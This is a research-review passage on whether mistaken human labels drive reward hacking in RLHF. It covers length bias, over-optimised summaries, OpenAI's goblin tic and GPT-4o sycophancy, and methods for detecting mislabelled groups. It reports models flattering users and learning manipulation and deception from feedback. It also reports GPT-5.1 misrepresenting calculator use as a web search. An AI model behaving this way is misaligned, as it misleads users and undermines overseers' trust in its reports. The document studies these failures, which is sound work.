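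Quality control was unlikely to catch a shortcut that annotators shared. Scale AI had a few trusted annotators label many examples, and mixed the ones on which several of them agreed into the ordinary work as test questions. It dropped freelancers who did badly on these. If the trusted annotators preferred copied text too, freelancers who used the shortcut would have been more likely to pass. Labels also had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after training had finished.

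### A second look at the copied sentences

A year later, an overlapping team studied the same two kinds of text with different annotators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). These annotators also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the references. The three-sentence excerpts were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a statistical adjustment for length.

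Stiennon and colleagues suspected an error and reread a sample of 143 judgements. In 20 of them, an annotator had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of those 20, the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers would see the headline. In 10 of the 20, the reference contained information that was not in the article. They concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable and the references were poor.

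On news articles, careful annotators also preferred copied text to the references, which weakens the case for annotation error in the 2019 news data. That preference had been the main reason to suspect that the earlier annotators took a shortcut. They may still have taken it, but if so, it often led them to a defensible choice.

On Reddit posts, the 2019 annotators preferred the first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did badly with their annotators. This may be because people often begin a Reddit post with background. In one example, the first two sentences give the writer's age and say that she has two jobs, but they don't say what went wrong at work. An annotator who prefers such a summary has probably not considered what the post is about.

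The comparison is imperfect because the second team had removed many weak references from the Reddit data, including all those under 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The 2019 annotators may often have had to choose between copied sentences and a very poor reference. The 2019 labels are therefore only suspected of being wrong, and the case is stronger for Reddit than for news.

### Training and monitoring the annotators

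Stiennon and colleagues blamed the earlier mismatch partly on how the labels had been collected, so they switched from collecting labels continuously during training to sending annotators large batches of comparisons. After each batch, they retrained the models on all the labels so far. This gave them time to check the annotators' work.

The researchers also supervised the annotators much more closely. New recruits completed paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers paid by the hour, which removed the direct reward for rushing, and they dismissed the weakest performers.

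Annotators had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This step seems well suited to preventing the suspected shortcut, because copied sentences that lack context are hard to interpret, and an annotator would notice this problem before they could recognise the copying. The researchers introduced the step to reveal ambiguities and did not test its effect on copying separately.

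The researchers compared their own choices with the annotators' on pairs of summaries, where guessing would give 50% agreement. On outputs from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, annotators agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other less often, about 69% of the time. This is the reverse of the 2019 pattern on Reddit and is what we would expect if annotators shared the researchers' standard but sometimes made mistakes.

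Majority votes support this interpretation. Most comparisons had a single label, but where there were enough labels, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting removes independent mistakes but not shared ones, so at least some of the mistakes were independent. The team also included the same kind of comparison in most batches to check whether the annotators' standards changed over time, and the results stayed roughly constant.

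These checks use the researchers' judgement as the standard, so they cannot reveal mistakes that the researchers share. This is reasonable for summaries of Reddit posts, but Stiennon and colleagues warn against it for tasks where people disagree about what counts as good.

The new generators did not learn to copy habitually from their sources. The researchers measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that appeared in the same order in the source. On Reddit posts, this share was 48.9% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained by imitation and 46.0% after training on annotators' choices. In the smaller model, it rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%. On news articles, it also fell in the larger model and rose in the smaller one.

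The better labels may not be the only cause of the improvement in 2020, because the two experiments also differed in their starting models. The 2020 generators had all learned to imitate reference summaries before reinforcement learning. In 2019, generators with that preparation copied only 6% of their sentences on Reddit, even though their labels came from the old procedure. The starting model's copying rate does not explain this, since the two starting models in 2019 copied about equally often on Reddit. The annotators did not favor less copying either, since they preferred the generator that copied heavily to the better-prepared one 80% of the time on Reddit. The preparation seems to have made copying harder to learn, and it could account for much of the improvement in 2020. Separating the two causes would require training the same starting model on both sets of labels.

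### Length in the summaries

Length may also have influenced the annotators, since the 2020 generators tended to write close to the limit of 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues had already restricted the reference summaries to those of 24 to 48 tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from the source of each summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates how often annotators would prefer one source to another if the summaries were equally long.

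After this correction, the larger generator still beat the reference summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before. Length accounted for about a third of its apparent advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size, so the generator had also improved in other ways.

The reward model favoured length somewhat more than the annotators did. When two outputs came from the larger imitation-trained model, annotators chose the longer one 57% of the time and the larger reward model chose it 60% of the time. The difference was clearer in a test where annotators rewrote summaries to improve them, and other annotators and the reward model compared each rewrite with the original. When the rewrite was longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time. When it was shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% or 66% (the paper gives both figures).

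The annotators may have been right to prefer longer summaries. Their instructions gave the most weight to capturing the essence of the post and ranked conciseness near the bottom. Within a limit of 48 tokens, a longer summary can usually cover more of what matters. The reward model may instead have overvalued length, which often accompanied good coverage. If so, it would penalise edits that make a summary both shorter and better.

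### When the annotators reject what they trained

Stiennon and colleagues also deliberately over-optimised generators against an earlier reward model, varying the KL coefficient to control how much training could change them. Annotators then compared the outputs with reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the annotators' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries.

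The paper includes samples from a generator at a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two main generators. A complaint about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by some swearing and "pls halp". The samples still convey the gist of the posts, but annotators can hardly have taught the reward model to score this style highly.

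The optimiser found a style of summary that the reward model overrated because its training comparisons, which came from generators that had changed much less, did not cover that style well. Annotators disliked these summaries when they saw them, so labelling errors did not cause the problem. Summary quality also declines when researchers optimise ROUGE, a fixed formula that involves no annotators. In a best-of-N test, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward models.

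The pleas for help may have a more specific cause. About 62% of the Reddit posts came from two forums about relationships, where people usually want advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. The researchers tested whether the reward models also favoured this ending where it was inappropriate, by adding "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. This preference seems to come from an accidental correlation. Many of the over-optimised samples end with a similar request, though the paper does not trace them to this preference.

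Asking the original annotators to judge a trained generator thus helps to locate the fault. If they reject its outputs, the reward model has predicted their preferences wrongly, probably because of a coverage gap or an accidental correlation. If they approve, as they did of the copied summaries in 2019, the reward model has predicted their preferences well, and someone else has to decide whether those preferences are mistaken. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a generator with the same people who had trained it, because training rewards the generator for exploiting their quirks.

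### Length in answers to questions

Answers to questions, unlike summaries, have no natural length limit. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) measures how much of the increase in reward during training comes from longer answers. It groups answers of similar length and compares each group's average reward before and after training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It then averages these gains, weighting each group by its number of answers, and divides the result by the total gain in reward. This gives the share of the total gain that length does not explain.

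Suppose, for example, that short answers earn a reward of 0 and long ones a reward of 1, and that half the answers are long before training. Training raises the share of long answers to 90% and adds 0.008 to the reward for both lengths. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.908, but only 0.008 of that 0.408 gain, about 2%, comes from better scores at the same length. The rest comes from writing more long answers.

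For WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between answers to questions, all but 2 per cent of the reward gained in training came with a shift towards longer answers. The gain also depended heavily on length for RLCD, a set of machine-made comparisons, and somewhat less for Stack, which draws on a question-and-answer website. Rewards rose within most length groups, but unevenly and by much less than they did through the shift to longer outputs.

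The paper also trained generators with a reward based on length alone, and they performed about as well as generators trained with the ordinary reward model. This suggests that generators trained with the ordinary model gained little from anything it had learned from human comparisons besides a preference for length. But the length-trained generators beat two comparison systems even when their own outputs were shorter, so training for length must also have changed what they wrote, perhaps by encouraging more detail.

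These results establish that training amplified length. Wrong labels are a possible cause, but *A Long Way to Go* gives no direct evidence of them. The calculation counts every benefit of a longer answer as an effect of length, including any useful facts it adds. Annotators who preferred fuller answers may have been right in most cases, as the audits suggest they often are. The reward model may also have exaggerated a weak preference, or learned one from random errors in the labels. In the length-only experiment, the evaluation could have favoured longer answers too, in which case equal performance would partly reflect a shared bias.

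More recent work still treats length as a problem. Lamparth and colleagues call the link between length and reward a recurring example of a false signal, both in reinforcement learning and in direct preference optimisation, although the studies they cite for this date from 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with a recent public reward model and four random seeds, to test a length penalty rather than to measure how much of the reward gain comes from length. Without the penalty, the model's accuracy on factual questions and its expressed confidence both stayed at their starting levels. This is weak evidence that ordinary training with a modern reward model leaves factual accuracy intact, because it comes from one small model, and the answers may have changed in other ways.

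### Real data without wrong labels

Pang and colleagues followed their Sudoku experiments with training runs on real human ratings. In three of these runs, the generator learned useless habits that could have arisen even if every label had been correct.

The first run used expert ratings of Chinese-to-English translations. Experts marked up to five of the most serious errors in each translation, and the reward model learned to predict whether each token lay in an error-free stretch. The experts had treated 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. During reinforcement learning, the translator began to add ellipses, which almost always earned the maximum reward, until more than three-quarters of its translations contained them. BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 23.1 for the imitation-trained translator to at most 21.0. The KL coefficient was 0.1, a hundred times larger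 than in a well-known chatbot project that the paper cites.

The experts judged each ellipsis in its own sentence, and an ellipsis that is correct in one sentence may be wrong in another. The translator then added ellipses where they did not belong. (Because the experts could mark only five errors, they might not have marked a misplaced ellipsis in a very bad translation, but the result does not depend on this.) We can therefore treat the labels as correct and the link between ellipses and quality as accidental.

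Repeating the training changed which token the translator overused. In one run it was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the rated translations and was marked error-free about 95% of the time. Where the reference translation described countries that had reported evidence of a virus, the translator wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". In another run, the phrase "in accordance with" became common. A fixed mistake by the annotators would have favoured the same feature each time, so it is hard to blame for a habit that changes between runs. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular tokens would only make the translator overuse others, some of them harder to notice.

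The second run is closer to the copying experiment. In AgreeSum, a summarisation task, the generator reads several articles and must write a summary faithful to all of them. Annotators had judged whether existing summaries were faithful to individual articles, and a classifier trained on their answers supplied the reward. The classifier was 79% accurate on held-out examples. No summary in the classifier's training data was shorter than 7 tokens, but after reinforcement learning more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most 2 tokens.

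A two-token summary makes almost no claims, so it can hardly contradict an article. As in the 2019 experiment, the reward focused on accuracy, and the generator learned that it could easily be accurate without summarising much. But annotators in 2019 saw the copied summaries during training and chose them, whereas nobody had rated any two-token summaries in AgreeSum, so the classifier accepted them because of a gap in the rated data.

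The third run had a similar gap in its rating data but did less damage. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator to maximise BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality based on expert ratings. The average score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of source texts longer than 180 tokens became more repetitive as the score rose. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences, so it had few examples from which to learn that such repetition is bad. Early in the translator's training, BLEURT gave long translations with this much repetition an average of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with little. The problem persisted even with a large KL coefficient.

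A bug in the training code can make a generator produce terrible text even if the reward model is perfect. While training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. It also reversed the KL penalty, so the text remained fluent. Annotators had correctly followed an instruction to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. With the reward reversed, the generator soon wrote only such continuations, even for innocent openings. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

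## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots can track how a behavior spreads across millions of conversations and inspect the rewards used in training. They rarely publish the labels behind those rewards, so outsiders can sometimes trace a behavior to a reward but can seldom trace it to an annotator.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. Users had complained that the new model was overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

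The increase first looked alarming with GPT-5.4, when goblin mentions became even more common. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and one called Nerdy came with an instruction to use language playfully. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction explained part of this, but goblin mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

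OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness rather than the words themselves. In either case, training could be expected to make the words more common.

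### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but OpenAI found that during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that instruction. The same network writes all the responses, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. A separate cause acting on every response would produce the same pattern, but only one reward stood out in the audit.

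OpenAI also describes a feedback loop caused by reusing outputs. Developers can train a new model to imitate text that an earlier model wrote during reinforcement learning. If the reward has already made goblins common in that text, the new model learns to mention them too. It then mentions goblins more often during its own reinforcement learning, and those outputs can also become training examples.

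The KL penalty gives little protection against this loop, because it doesn't penalize a generator for mentioning goblins as often as its starting model did. Suppose the reward triples the odds of a goblin in each generation of models, and each new model starts by imitating the last one exactly. A word in 0.1% of outputs would then reach 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.6% in three generations. If developers then removed the reward, exact imitation would keep the word at 2.6%, so reused text can preserve a habit after its original cause is gone.

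OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The examples it was trained to imitate contained many goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

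These examples could have taught GPT-5.5 the habit, but how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI does not report a training run without them, or say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward.

### Where the taste for goblins came from

OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", but does not explain how it built the reward. It may have trained a reward model on people's ratings, or used a language model to judge how nerdy each output was. OpenAI does not mention annotators or wrong labels.

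Annotators may have overrated any answer that mentioned a goblin, as the careless negotiation annotators overrated length. Or they may have been right to prefer certain playful answers that happened to contain creatures, in which case the reward model learned an accidental correlation. If a language model did the scoring, the preference may have come from that model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's traits can pass through its scores to the model in training.

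Every rating may also have been right. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A person who rates one answer at a time has no reason to mark it down, and cannot see that thousands of other answers make the same joke. The fault would then lie in scoring each output separately when the value of a joke depends on how often it recurs. This would not be an annotation error, because a perfectly competent annotator who relabelled the data would change nothing.

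The goblins are therefore good evidence that a reward can favour a marker and that training can amplify and spread it, but they are not evidence either way about whether annotators made mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An earlier case at OpenAI involved labels known to come from users. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

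In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

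A hypothetical example shows how sensitive such a balance can be. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.9 higher. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, the flattering reply earns 0.08 less in total. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it earns 0.06 more. At β = 0.1, the first pair of weights cuts the odds of flattery by more than half and the second raises them by about 80%, even though the labels are the same.

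Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and none of those that could have delayed the launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the company was judging the update partly by the kind of feedback it had used in training. A bias towards flattery would have improved both the trial result and the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this sort of evaluation in 2019.

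*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky and understood this to be the first update with an additional reward based on it. In its first explanation, however, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. The two posts don't make clear how much of the signal was new.

### Whether momentary approval is an annotation error

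A thumbs-up accurately shows that a user liked a reply. It becomes a label of quality only when developers train on it, and whether that label is wrong depends on their goal. If they want to please users in the moment, a thumbs-up for flattery is correct. But OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. By that standard, users who give flattery a thumbs-up are labelling an identifiable group of bad replies as good, which fits the definition of a systematic annotation error.

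The term fits some users better than others. A user who believes a poor business plan is brilliant because the chatbot praised it has misjudged the reply, and might take back the thumbs-up once the business fails. But one who knows the praise is empty and enjoys it anyway has made no mistake, because nobody asked whether the praise was deserved. There, the developers are at fault for treating a report of enjoyment as a judgment of quality. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would probably correct more labels of the first kind than of the second. Neither post-mortem covers how often users approved of flattering replies, or why.

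A small group of misled users may be enough to cause reward exploitation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception, even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable. A group that small would barely affect an average over all users.

### Hearts and farewells

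In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so the researchers built a training set of a million messages in which 10% had hearts. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

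| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation. The generator learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish with "Bye!" several turns in a row. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Length hardly changed. Han and colleagues had made sure beforehand that the reward model's scores depended little on it.

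The hearts on farewells were probably honest opinions rather than mistakes. Users who enjoyed a conversation marked its last message, but the farewell had not made the conversation good. This looks like an accidental correlation, like the one that led the negotiating agents of 2017 to say "I agree" before a counter-offer. The reward model had also correctly predicted what users would do. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, and in the live test hearts increased from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages at the highest weight.

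The same data contain a better candidate for a systematic annotation error. The researchers counted every message without a heart as a negative example, including good messages that users left alone. Users seldom react warmly to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid ones. Valid refusals are an identifiable group, and if a heart is meant to indicate quality, nearly all of their labels are wrong in the same direction. Trying to filter out the unsafe examples barely reduced the bias, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset it. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. The bias may have contributed, but so may the smaller share of training that went to safety.

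### A wrong answer and a bug

In the February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a behaviour it calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes wavered between two answers to a problem, often because the label that determined the reward was incorrect. In one geometry problem, the correct area was 24, but training had rewarded 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48, and finally gave 48 as its answer. Anthropic traced this answer to an internal feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model processed the problem statement, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

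The wrong label caused a wrong output, but answering "48" gets no reward on other problems. As with the programs that passed Zhang's weak tests, the generator had no marker it could use more widely. Anthropic did not see this kind of behaviour in ordinary pilot use.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this "calculator hacking" as reward hacking, and it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour measured in the study. According to a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, apparently from OpenAI, a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. Like a systematic annotation error, such a bug rewards the same habit on many different questions, but better annotators could not have prevented it.

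### What outsiders would need

Outsiders can estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves by having it continue public conversations. OpenAI tested this method on its own models with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimates of undesired behaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the company used its own recent conversations. But these rates do not show what caused the behaviour, and companies say little about their training data. For example, the GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI, 2026) lists the sources as public internet text, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers.

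Bogdanovici notes in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the goblin account lacks absolute rates and confidence intervals. The account also does not quantify how much of the effect came from the Nerdy instruction, the reward, the reused outputs or users who imitated the model. Those figures would clarify how the habit spread, but not whether anyone had mislabelled an output.

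To test that, outsiders would need the instructions given to the annotators or judge model, and a sample of rated outputs with and without the marker. Independent annotators could then rate the sample without seeing the original labels. If they mostly disagreed with the original labels on outputs with the marker, and always in the same direction, those labels would probably contain a systematic error. If the conversations were private, a company could let outside auditors run this test on its own premises.

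The company would also have to show that the error changed the generator. It could train two copies of the same starting model, one with the original labels and one with the disputed labels corrected, and report how often each copy used the marker. It would need several runs of each, because the habits that emerge can vary by chance. The starting model also could not have been trained on reused outputs that contain the marker, or both copies might begin with the habit. Han and colleagues came closest to such an experiment with their three versions, but they varied the weight of the reward, not the labels.

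## Tests of ways to detect mislabelled groups

A company that holds its own labels can search them for mislabelled groups before training a generator, then watch the trained generator for their effects. Several methods for this exist, but most tests of them either use planted errors or show only that a reward model favours some feature.

### Why the usual checks fail

Annotators who share a shortcut agree with one another, and their held-out labels contain the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of 1,000 negotiation replies.

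Another common check is to train a model on the labels and look for labels to which it gives a low probability. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a well-known version in *Confident Learning*. It works with any model that predicts a probability for each class, according to *Label Errors*, a set of MIT lecture slides. The procedure counts the examples that have one label but for which the model gives another label a high enough probability. From these counts it estimates how often each true class receives each wrong label. It then ranks the examples by how likely they are to be mislabelled, so that developers can remove those at the top.

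Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the example's true class. They acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that there are exceptions, and the negotiation data are one. Annotators mislabelled all 30 of the long ineffective replies and none of the 570 short ones, whereas the assumption would give each of the 600 the same 5% chance of a wrong label. A model trained on these labels will predict with near certainty that any long reply is effective, so its predictions will match all 30 wrong labels. Predicting each label with a model trained on the other examples does not help, because the other long ineffective replies are mislabelled too.

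The assumption that the error rate depends only on the class suits comparisons even less. The two classes are "first reply better" and "second reply better", so if developers shuffle the order, such errors amount to random flipping. The method can even flag the wrong labels. When annotators simply pick the longer reply in 40% of comparisons between equally good replies, the longer reply wins 70% of the time. A model trained on these choices gives the lowest probability to the 30% that favour the shorter reply. Those choices all came from annotators who were judging on the merits, so removing them would make the bias worse.

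### Influence functions and a trusted sample

To contradict an error that the training labels repeat, a detector needs information from elsewhere. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, take it from a small validation set of comparisons whose labels they trust. For each training comparison, they estimate whether giving it slightly more weight would make the reward model better or worse at predicting the trusted labels. The estimate is

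influence of comparison i = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on comparison i with respect to the reward model's parameters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and g_val is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set. Extra weight on comparison i moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹g_i, and multiplying this movement by g_val gives the change in the trusted loss. A comparison with positive influence is therefore harmful, because giving it more weight raises the trusted loss.

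Suppose, for example, that a reward model has one parameter, the reward advantage of long replies, and that training has settled at 0.85, so the model's predicted probability that a long reply wins is 70%. The gradient is −0.3 for a comparison that the long reply won and 0.7 for one that the short reply won, and H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the trusted set is one comparison won by the short reply, each long win in the training data has an influence of −0.7 × (−0.3) / 0.21 = 1.0, and each short win has an influence of −2.3. The method therefore flags the long wins. If the long reply won the trusted comparison, the signs reverse and the method flags the short wins.

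This small model gives every long win the same score, whether or not the annotator was right. Only a reward model that uses other features of the replies can separate the correct labels from the mistaken ones. Inverting H is infeasible for a model with millions of parameters, so Min and colleagues approximate the inverse and compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. Their method processed 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours, compared with 29 for the method they built on.

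They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using a reward model with 8 billion parameters. To plant a length bias, they chose a fifth of the comparisons and made the longer reply the winner in each, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, they had two language models rate how sycophantic each reply was and reversed labels where the winner was slightly less sycophantic than the loser, which changed 4.17% of all labels. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 comparisons won by the shorter reply, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 won by the less sycophantic reply.

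The table shows each detector's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen planted error above a randomly chosen unaltered label. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the recorded choice | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's overall uncertainty (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
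| Distance from the trusted set as a whole (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The confidence and entropy scores use the same kind of evidence as confident learning, but not its full procedure. They did slightly better than guessing, probably because the planted length rule applied to only a fifth of the comparisons and the reward model could learn from the rest. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, two models from 2024, which reply was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions found 5.3 percentage points more of the length errors than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. For sycophancy errors, the margins were 14.8 points over GPT-4o and 11.9 over Gemini.

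An AUC of 0.8 still leaves reviewers with a lot to read. To catch 80% of the planted length errors, the detector also had to flag about a third of the unaltered labels. Reviewers would have to read roughly 5,500 flagged comparisons, of which about one in seven contained a planted error, compared with one in 15 in the data as a whole. For sycophancy, about one in 16 flagged comparisons contained a planted error, compared with about one in 24 overall.

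A simple rule that flags every comparison won by the longer reply would have been a useful baseline. It would catch all the planted length errors, since they all favoured the longer reply. If longer replies won 57% of the original training comparisons, as they did in the validation data, the rule would also flag about 61% of the unaltered labels, giving an AUC of about 0.7. Much of the gain over guessing may therefore come from recognising which reply is longer.

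### What the trusted set has to contain

The trusted comparisons determine what the method can find. When Min and colleagues replaced the set of short winners with a set of long winners, the AUC fell to 0.202, nearly reversing the original result, as expected from the one-parameter example. A set containing both kinds scored between the two. Auditors therefore have to suspect a particular bias and choose trusted examples that go against it.

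The set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the examples have to resemble the training data. The AUC for length was only 0.620 with short winners from HelpSteer2, which has different prompts and newer replies.

Min and colleagues then applied the method to HH-RLHF without altering any labels. Four reviewers, including two of the paper's authors, judged the 100 most suspicious comparisons and 100 random ones without knowing which reply the original label favoured.

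| Sample | Reviewers disagreed with the label | Agreed | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is better evidence than the planted errors, because the mistakes were already in a widely used data set. In the published examples for length, annotators had chosen long replies with false or irrelevant statements over shorter, more accurate ones. But to show that errors tend to favour longer replies, reviewers would need to judge two more groups as well as the random sample: random comparisons won by the longer reply, and random comparisons won by the shorter one. The sycophancy result is harder to interpret because reviewers also disagreed with a third of the randomly sampled labels.

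Reversing flagged labels automatically can overshoot. After Min and colleagues had reversed half as many labels again as they had planted, the reward model's accuracy on comparisons won by shorter replies rose from 49.9% to 64.1%. On comparisons won by longer replies, it fell from 44.9% to 38.1%, below the 41.8% of a model trained on the original data. (These accuracies are puzzling. Even the model trained on the original data agreed with only about 49% of the length validation labels overall, no better than a coin toss.)

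A simulation in the same paper suggests that experts' ordinary judgements can reveal a bias that nobody specified in advance. People had rated each reply for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated novice labelled 8,218 comparisons using poor weights for these four scores, while a simulated expert labelled 432 using better ones. Min and colleagues split the novice's labels into a more harmful and a less harmful half, then fitted a linear classifier to find the weights that best separated them. Adopting these weights raised the novice's agreement with the expert by 15.8 percentage points, from about 73%. However, the researchers had supplied the four relevant features, which somebody would have to find when working with real labels.

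### Searching for markers nobody suspected

An auditor who suspects a bias toward length can build a trusted set of good short replies, but few would have thought to build one for a marker as unexpected as goblins. Other methods therefore search the data for markers. Some start from the annotators' choices and others from the reward model's scores, so they measure different things.

Movva and colleagues start with choices between two replies. They turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder then re-expresses each difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for a given pair. The researchers give a language model five comparisons where a feature is strong, and it describes how the replies differ. To check the description, a smaller language model applies it to 300 other comparisons,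 and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

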